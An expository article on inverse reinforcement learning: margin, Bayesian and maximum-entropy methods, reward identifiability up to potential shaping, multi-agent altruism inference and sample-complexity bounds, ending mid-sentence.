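# Inverse reinforcement learning from few, noisy or strategic demonstrations

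## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at almost the same equations.

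Engineers turned to IRL because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and pedestrian safety without assigning a number to each. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Because such a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify, they propose learning the reward from demonstrations.

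### The decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value;
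- a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each state, or to each state and action.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from a given starting state:

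$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state.

In IRL, the reward function is unknown, and an algorithm called the learner infers it from demonstrations. These are recorded sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator, which can be a person or a program. In the classic versions of the problem, the learner is given the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces its actions. The simplest model is that the demonstrator always takes the best action.

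### Inferring a reward and copying behaviour

Inferring the reward lets a learner adapt when circumstances change, which it can't do if it only fits a policy that copies what the demonstrator did in each state. Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between A and B, one worth 1 to it and the other 0, and picks A. A copying algorithm stores "pick A" and keeps picking A even if choosing A later carries a penalty of two units. A learner that has correctly inferred the reward can calculate that A is now worth −1 and switch to B.

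Economists rely on the same property to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation to show how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what those owners would do under different taxes.

Learning a reward can also take fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator's actions. Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks a cell lay in. Their IRL method approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. An algorithm that repeated the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. The comparison favours IRL somewhat, because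 the IRL learner was given the right 64 blocks in advance and had to find only 64 numbers, while the copier had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells.

Copying also goes wrong when the demonstrator sees more than the learner does. A demonstrator who knows which bridge is out never checks a map, so a learner that copies them never learns to check one. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) infers a reward and then plans using only what the learner can see. Because the demonstrations contain no searching, the method needs a prior assumption about how heavily searching is penalised.

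### Margin methods

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator whose whole policy is available and optimal, and asked which rewards fit. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and label the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ everywhere. Write $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The policy's value satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Action $a_1$ is the best one in every state exactly when it leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action does, that is, when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ for every $a$. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out these steps. Putting the two together gives the condition

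$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because an agent that cares about nothing can do anything. So do many other rewards, and the learner needs some further rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell's rule is to prefer the reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by the widest margin, added up over states:

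$$\max_R\ \sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda\lVert R\rVert_1, \qquad |R(s)|\le R_{\max}$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the rewards would have no bound without the cap $R_{\max}$, and that the penalty $\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$ favours sparse rewards, with most states at zero. If the demonstrator chooses A over B once and the penalty is small, A gets the value $R_{\max}$ and B gets $-R_{\max}$. The demonstration shows only that A is preferred, since the cap alone sets the size of the difference.

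Abbeel and Ng dropped the need for a complete policy. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where a feature might be "in the right-hand lane" or "has just hit another car". The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)=E[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)]$ is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy runs up. The learner estimates this quantity for the demonstrator, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the demonstrations. It then repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$:

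$$\max_{w,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu(\pi_j)+t \ \text{ for all } j,\qquad \lVert w\rVert_2\le 1$$

Next the algorithm computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When $t$ falls below a small tolerance, some mixture of the policies on the list has almost the same feature totals as the demonstrator, and so earns almost the same reward whatever the true weights are. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's reward.

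A margin method learns little from contradictory demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator picks A, A and then B. Once "always A" and "always B" are both among the candidate policies, no weights make the demonstrator better than both, so the margin drops to zero, and the closest match is a policy that picks A two times in three. If B was a mistake, this policy repeats it at the same rate as the demonstrator. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argues that a later margin method similarly breaks down when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which happens often with imperfect demonstrators.

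### Bayesian IRL and Boltzmann rationality

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up looking for a single answer. Their learner starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward and revises it with each observed action. That requires a behavioural model in which mistakes are possible, and they chose one in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

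$$P(a\,|\,s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution of the same form in physics. The parameter $\beta$ says how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. (Economists usually keep the letter $\beta$ for the discount factor.) Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a reward after demonstrations $D$:

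$$P(R\,|\,D)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\,|\,s_i,R)$$

The margin method is a special case of Bayesian inference. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward given a Laplace prior, under which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The penalty $\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$ corresponds to this prior.

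The result is a distribution over rewards, and the learner can minimise its expected loss by planning for the average reward. Inferring the distribution takes a lot of computation because, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, the standard method has to solve a planning problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times, to get from a reward to its $Q$ values.

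Choosing between A and B requires no planning, because nothing follows the choice. Suppose the two hypotheses, "prefers A by one unit" and "prefers B by one unit", start out equally likely. A demonstrator who prefers A picks it with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$, and one who prefers B picks A with probability $1/(e^\beta+1)$. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^\beta$, so each choice of A multiplies the odds on "prefers A" by $e^\beta$, and each choice of B divides them by $e^\beta$.

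| Observed choices | Belief in "prefers A", $\beta=1$ | Belief in "prefers A", $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 99.3% |
| A, A, A | 95% | 99.99997% |
| A, A, B | 73% | 99.3% |
| B | 27% | 0.7% |

Only the lead of A over B matters. Five choices of A at $\beta=1$ are worth exactly as much as one at $\beta=5$.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers, whose data they described as inherently noisy. They kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching features and asked a different question about it. Many probability distributions over paths produce the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, so which should the learner use? Their answer was the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one, because any other would build in preferences that the features do not call for. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

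$$P(\zeta\,|\,\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature totals and $\theta$ the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely.

The learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals, the average log-probability of a demonstration is $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. The slope of the first term with respect to $\theta$ is just $\tilde f$. Differentiating $\log Z$ brings down a factor of $f_\zeta$ for each path and divides by $Z$, which leaves the feature totals weighted by the model's own path probabilities. Hence

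$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\,|\,\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the gap between the observed feature counts and those the current weights $\theta$ predict. If drivers average ten miles of motorway a trip and the model predicts six, the weight on motorway miles goes up, which makes motorway routes more probable and narrows the gap. At the best $\theta$ the feature counts match, as Abbeel and Ng required.

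For the choices A, A, B, the gap closes when the model predicts A two times in three, which makes the reward for A higher than that for B by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Unlike the margin method, this method still finds a preference for A. The 0.69 combines how much the demonstrator cares with how reliably it chooses, since a preference of one unit at $\beta=0.69$ predicts the same choices. If all three choices agree, the fit keeps improving as the preference grows, so the estimate grows without bound unless it is constrained. Ziebart and colleagues discuss a penalty on the weights whose strength depends on how uncertain the feature averages are.

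The maximum entropy model also differs from Ramachandran and Amir's in how it assigns probability. Suppose there are three equally good routes, and two of them share their first turning. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives each first turning 50%, so the two routes that share a turning get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Where outcomes are partly random, the 2008 version was only an approximation, and it favoured risky behaviour because it counted the randomness of outcomes as part of the entropy. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's actions, as Rawat and Rust describe. Later methods for larger problems, including adversarial IRL, build on the same model.

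The repaired version leads back to a Boltzmann rule for single actions, but with a different $Q$. Ramachandran and Amir's $Q^*$ assumes that the demonstrator may err now but will act perfectly from the next step on, while the maximum entropy $Q$ allows for later randomness too. In IRL, this randomness usually represents error or a taste for variety. In the economists' version, the demonstrator makes no errors, and its payoffs include random terms that it can see but the observer cannot. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict identical behaviour if those terms have the right distribution, so a surprising B may be an error or a good decision made for a reason that was not recorded.

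### Few, noisy and strategic demonstrations

Demonstrations are few when they don't settle which of the plausible rewards is correct, even though the behavioural model is right. At $\beta=1$, a single choice of A leaves a 27% chance that the demonstrator prefers B. Choosing A three more times than B lowers that chance to 5%, and it takes a lead of five to get below 1%. The learner's uncertainty is justified in all these cases, and more demonstrations will reduce it.

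Noisy demonstrations contain mistakes or contradict one another. Suppose the demonstrator prefers A but its one recorded choice is B. A learner that assumes $\beta=5$ then assigns 99.3% probability to the wrong answer. If 5 is the right value, such mistakes happen 0.7% of the time, so the learner's confidence is calibrated on average. If the demonstrator's true $\beta$ is 1, they happen 27% of the time, and the learner is just as confident in the wrong answer each time. Contradictions can also come from pooling people. If one person prefers and chooses A and another prefers and chooses B, the two choices cancel out, and the learner assigns even odds to A and B even though both people have a preference.

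All the formulas so far assume a literal demonstrator, one who simply does the task. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward and is not, for instance, exploring. A strategic demonstrator also considers what the learner will infer. It may be pedagogic, choosing actions that teach the learner its preference. A literal demonstrator with $\beta=1$ who prefers A will pick it three times in a row only 39% of the time, whereas a teacher can do so every time and make the learner 95% sure that it prefers A. A demonstrator that wants to hide its preference can alternate between A and B, which keeps the learner at even odds. One that wants to mislead can pick B once, giving up one unit of reward, and a learner that assumes $\beta=5$ will be 99.3% sure that it prefers B.

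More data does not solve this last problem the way it solves scarcity. If the learner assigns a 10% probability to the demonstrator being a deceiver who always shows the option it does not want, then after one demonstration of B, its confidence that the demonstrator prefers B is 89% instead of 99.3%. Nine more demonstrations of B leave it at 89%, because a deceiver would have produced them too.

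## What unlimited demonstrations can and cannot reveal

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner would know exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Even if its behavioural model is also correct, it may be unable to tell which reward function the demonstrator has. A reward function is identifiable if these data would single it out. In most settings, they only narrow the possibilities to a set of reward functions, and the size of that set depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions.

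In a simple example, a traveller can go straight to a destination, where the journey ends, or pass through a town on the way. The true rewards are $d=1$ for the direct road, $r_1=0$ for the leg to the town and $r_2=2$ for the leg from the town to the destination. With a discount factor of 0.9, going through the town is worth $0+0.9\times2=1.8$, against 1 for the direct road.

### A demonstrator who never errs

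An optimal traveller goes through the town every time, so the learner can conclude only that $r_1+0.9r_2\ge d$, which rules out half of all possible rewards. Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal policy is a list of such inequalities, one for each action the demonstrator does not take in each state. The rewards that satisfy all of them make up the feasible reward set.

This set is a cone. If a reward satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy them. The reward that is zero everywhere is the tip of the cone and always satisfies the inequalities, so finding one feasible reward is trivial. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) therefore aims to recover the whole set.

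In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe every reward that fits a demonstrator who sometimes takes each optimal action and never takes any other. Each state can have any value $\Psi(s)$. The expected reward must equal $\Psi(s)-\gamma E[\Psi(s')]$ for each action the demonstrator takes and be lower than that for every other action. The state values and the penalties for rejected actions are therefore free. A zero reward fits only a demonstrator who takes every action, because it makes every action optimal. If the learner sees only the paths an optimal demonstrator follows, the rewards in states off those paths are even less constrained.

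### What errors add

A traveller who follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ goes through the town 69% of the time. The learner can calculate the log-odds from that frequency, $\log(0.69/0.31)=0.8$, and conclude that $r_1+0.9r_2-d=0.8$. This equation replaces the inequality that the learner would get from a perfect demonstrator, who shows only which action is best. Errors are informative in this model because errors that lose more reward are rarer, so their frequency measures how much better one action is than another.

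The equation still leaves many rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which ones for the maximum entropy model. In that model the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, in which a smoothed maximum takes the place of the ordinary one:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad v(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

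The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)=e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-v(s))}$. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$R(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Every reward consistent with the policy must have this form for some $v$. By the theorem, any $v$ also gives such a reward. If we choose an arbitrary $v$ and define $R$ by the formula, then $R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$ equals $v(s)+\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)$. Substituting this for $Q$ in the second half of the soft Bellman equation turns the sum into $e^{\beta v(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|s)$, which equals $e^{\beta v(s)}$ because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation, and because $\gamma<1$ it is the only solution. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward.

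Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 50 numbers. The policy gives only 40 independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

Two rewards built from different choices of $v$ differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It takes a function of the state, the potential $\Phi$, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

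$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward when the demonstrator enters a state $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ when the demonstrator leaves it, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After discounting, these terms cancel along any path except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state, which no action can change. Skalse and colleagues proved that Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model leaves the same ambiguity as the maximum entropy model. If the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, both models also leave a second ambiguity. The learner can then shift reward between an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

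For the traveller, a potential of 10 on the town turns the true reward into a very different one:

| Reward | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $d$ | Through the town, $\gamma=0.9$ | Through the town, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1 | 69% | 50% |
| Shaped | 9 | −8 | 1 | 69% | 98% |
| Anchored | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

One traveller likes taking the road out of a town, while another loves arriving in the town and hates leaving it. If the discount factor is 0.9, no number of observed journeys will show which traveller has which preferences.

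The last row uses the classical identification result, which Kang credits to a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. The result relies on an anchor, an action whose reward the analyst fixes in advance in every state. The formula above, applied to the anchor, then gives one equation and one unknown value per state, and this system has exactly one solution. Anchoring the direct road and the road out of the town at zero gives $r_1=0.8$, which is wrong because the true rewards of those roads are 1 and 2.

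Setting $v$ to zero everywhere also gives a unique answer. The reward is then $\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)$, so in each state, the actions the demonstrator takes more often have higher rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a standard form of IRL restricted to rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting a policy directly, so it has no advantage over copying the demonstrator.

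All of this assumes that $\beta$ is known. If it isn't, the scale of the reward is also unknown. In the choice between A and B, the traveller's gap of 0.8 could equally be a gap of 8 with $\beta=0.1$. An error in $\beta$ is fairly harmless, since Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it rescales the inferred reward without changing how policies rank. Other errors about how a person departs from rationality do more harm.

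### Two demonstrators with the same reward

In the last column of the table, a less patient traveller, with a discount factor of 0.5, goes through the town half the time under the true reward and almost always under the shaped one. So a learner that observes both a patient and an impatient traveller, and knows they share a reward, can tell the two rewards apart.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in environments with different transition probabilities. Each supplies a formula for $R$ with its own unknown values, and equating the two gives

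$$\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s')\Big]-\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s')\Big]=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}$$

There is one such equation for every state and action, so 10 states and 5 actions give 50 equations in 20 unknowns. That is usually enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour in these problems. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exceptions, which occur when one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in exactly the same way.

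Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Writing $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

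where $n$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. The rank counts the independent equations. There are $2n$ unknown values, and the missing one is the constant. When only the discount factor differs, the condition becomes simpler. Subtract the transition table of each other action from that of the first, stack the differences, and the result must have rank $n-1$.

The traveller's problem fails this test. It has three states, so the rank needs to be 2, but it is 1 because the traveller has a choice only at the starting point. The two travellers reveal that $r_2=2$ and that the direct road is worth one unit more than the leg to the town, but not whether those two rewards are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5, because a traveller has to leave the starting point either way. If travellers could also choose at the destination between staying and going back to the start, the rank would rise to 2.

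In a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards, Cao and colleagues gave a learner one exact policy, for a discount factor of 0.95. The learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When it was also given a policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors, from all six random starting points.

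The problem is easier here because those discount factors are far apart. With travellers at 0.90 and 0.89, the learner would have to calculate $r_2$ by dividing the difference between their log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in that difference would become an error of 5 in $r_2$. Cao and colleagues warn that recovering the reward from estimated policies depends on the equations being well conditioned, and Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the result of the rank test. The learner must also know that both demonstrators have the same reward, which is more plausible for one person in two environments than for two people assumed to differ only in patience.

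Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes regardless of what the demonstrators do, as the weather or a stock market might. This holds however many demonstrators there are. For example, a commuter's use of an umbrella shows how much she minds getting wet, but not whether she likes rain, because she can't affect how much it rains.

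### Narrowing the set by assumption

A learner with only one demonstrator can instead restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so any preference between them reflects the value of the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the demonstrator can choose between them from a common starting state, or if a chain of such choices connects them. When each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

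A robot on a chessboard that must move one square up, down or sideways each turn fails this condition. Every move changes the colour of its square, so it never chooses between colours, and a bonus for white squares would not change its behaviour. If it may also stand still, it can choose between colours and the condition holds. Rolland and colleagues point out that the general condition for a single demonstrator with a state-only reward is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. The recovery theorem of adversarial IRL also assumes a state-only reward. This assumption is wrong wherever actions themselves affect the reward, for example by using fuel. The data can sometimes expose the error, because there is an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state, so often no state-only reward fits.

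A deadline can help in a similar way. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a reward that stays the same over time can be identifiable from behaviour over a fixed number of steps, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random outcomes. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less, much as it would with a lower discount factor. A traveller with two steps left goes through the town 69% of the time. With one step left, the traveller can't collect $r_2$, so only $r_1$ and $d$ count, and the figure falls to 27%. The learner must be able to observe decisions in every state at a common time, so this approach also fails for the chessboard robot that can't stand still.

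If the reward changes from step to step, the ambiguity grows, because the learner can choose a new set of values at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) narrow the possibilities in two ways. Their first method looks for the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the final step, extending each period as far as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable amount of computing time. The second method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, so they solve an easier approximation. Neither method adds evidence about the demonstrator. Several rewards can share the smallest number of changes, and if a person's wishes changed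 more often than necessary to explain her behaviour, the first method would infer too few changes.

Rolland and colleagues consider a more familiar restriction, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

### Observing people in different company

When several agents act together, each one's surroundings include the behaviour of the others. Changing an agent's partners therefore changes the transition probabilities it faces, much as moving it to a new environment would. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on

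$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k$$

where $r_i$ is its own intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ its altruism. A selfish agent has $\lambda_i=0$, and a spiteful one has a negative $\lambda_i$.

If the learner observes only one group, it can recover the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping, even if it knows how altruistic each agent is. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the learner sees each agent in two groups whose behaviour differs enough to meet a rank condition, it can recover every agent's altruism $\lambda_i$ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. In one group, a wrong guess about an agent's altruism might be offset by a wrong guess about its partners' rewards, but the same guesses would not fit the behaviour in the other group. One extra agent is enough to form the necessary groups. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and that each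 is equally altruistic towards all the others.

Experiments tested the idea on simulated agents in a kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs work in pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the main method's error in intrinsic rewards was 0.016 when it saw all three pairs and 0.225 when it saw the same number of demonstrations from one pair. In random three-player games, the benefit of seeing several groups depended on the method. The main method's error in altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with several, while the error of an alternative that assumed the correct behavioural model fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. The alternative's prior assumptions about rewards may have resolved much of what the theorem leaves undetermined.

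Confusing the two parts of the reward can do harm. Villin and Dimitrakakis also built an artificial partner using rewards that an earlier method had inferred from one pair of chefs. When they raised the partner's intended altruism, the chef working with it did no better and sometimes worse.

### Where the remaining ambiguity matters

A learner doesn't need the true reward if every reward it might infer leads to the same decision. For a Boltzmann or maximum entropy demonstrator, all the consistent rewards rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Skalse concludes that the ambiguity is harmless in this case. If an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action, its behaviour determines which policies are optimal but generally not how the others rank. That ranking matters when the learner can't carry out the best policy and has to choose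 among worse ones.

Some changes of circumstance are harmless too. If the authorities charge a toll of one unit on the road out of the town, all three rewards in the table predict that just under half of the patient travellers will go through the town, because the shaping terms still cancel when a known amount is added to the reward. The Danish car tax forecasts relied on a similar change in what people pay. However, the toll and the reward must be in the same units, so the learner needs to know $\beta$. For a traveller with $\beta=0.1$ and rewards ten times as large, a toll of one unit would have little effect.

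Changes in what actions lead to are more dangerous. Skalse gives the example of a robot on a grid with faulty controls, where an attempt to move right takes it right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the move straight right and 3 and 1 for the diagonals, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two produce identical behaviour. Once someone repairs the controls, a robot maximising the first reward goes right and one maximising the second goes left. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, the demonstrations place no limit on the expected reward of the action concerned.

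That proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. Without them, the averaging trick fails, but shaping is still possible. Suppose the traveller reaches the town by bus, and the bus starts running straight through to the destination half the time. If the reward depends on boarding the bus but not on where it goes, the true reward makes boarding worth $0.5\times0.9\times2=0.9$, less than the direct road, while the shaped reward makes it worth $9-0.5\times0.9\times8=5.4$. If the reward depends instead on where the bus goes, the true and shaped rewards agree about the legs to and from the town, but earlier journeys don't show how the traveller values a bus that doesn't stop there.

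Demonstrations from more than one environment help even when they do not identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators will also produce an optimal policy in a third environment.

Skalse's theorems about transfer describe the worst case. He proves that after almost any change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, two previously indistinguishable rewards can be as far apart as his distance measure allows. These rewards can be extreme. If the traveller's discount factor falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the true reward still favours the town. A shaped reward that fits the old behaviour but now favours the direct road needs values such as $r_1=-72$ and $r_2=82$, about forty times the size of the true ones. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours rewards near zero would give such a reward very little weight.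 But if the discount factor falls to 0.5, the much milder shaped reward in the table is enough to change a prediction from 50% to 98%.

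## How many demonstrations are needed

A limited number of demonstrations adds sampling error to the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data. How many are enough depends on what the learner has to infer. Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta=5$ prefers A to B by one unit. The learner can identify the preferred option from a single choice, with a 0.7% chance of error. To estimate the size of the preference to within about 0.1, it needs about 600 choices. Only about four of them will be B, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that number.

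Most theorems about how much data is needed concern one of three goals: performing as well as the demonstrator, estimating the feasible reward set, or estimating a single reward chosen from that set by some convention.

### Performing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng proved that their feature-matching method needs at most

$$m=\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to earn, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a total discounted reward within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Here $k$ is the number of features, each between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the true reward weights add up to at most 1. The learner only reads the demonstrations, but it must be able to compute the best policy for any reward it considers. The demonstrator need not be optimal, and the number of states doesn't appear in the formula.

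With 10 features, an error of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the formula gives $200{,}000\times\log 400$, or about 1.2 million demonstrations, although Abbeel and Ng used only one demonstration in their driving simulator.

Part of the gap comes from how the error is scaled. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward can be as high as 10, so an error of 0.1 is only 1% of the range. Allowing an error of 10% reduces the required number of demonstrations to 12,000. Another part comes from the proof, which keeps the Euclidean distance between two lists of feature totals small, and this multiplies the required number by $k$. Because the weights add up to at most 1, matching each feature separately would be enough, which reduces the number to 1,200.

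The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can differ from its true value using only the range of the data. It allows for a demonstrator whose feature totals jump from one extreme to the other between demonstrations. Most demonstrators are more consistent, and a long demonstration already averages over many decisions. If each feature total typically varied by 5% of its range, a normal approximation would give eight demonstrations instead of 1,200.

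The driving test doesn't measure the learner's error, because there was no true reward to score the learner against. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner reproduced each style recognisably but was less accurate in the details. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. Abbeel and Ng also chose the final policy from each run by inspection.

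### Estimating the feasible reward set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can choose any state, action and time step and receive a sample of the next state and of the action the demonstrator would take in the chosen state at that time. The learner tries to recover the feasible reward set, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1. The error is the greatest distance from any reward in the true or estimated set to the nearest reward in the other, so the learner must neither miss feasible rewards nor include rewards far from any feasible one.

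For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ time steps, they proved that in the hardest problems any learner needs on the order of

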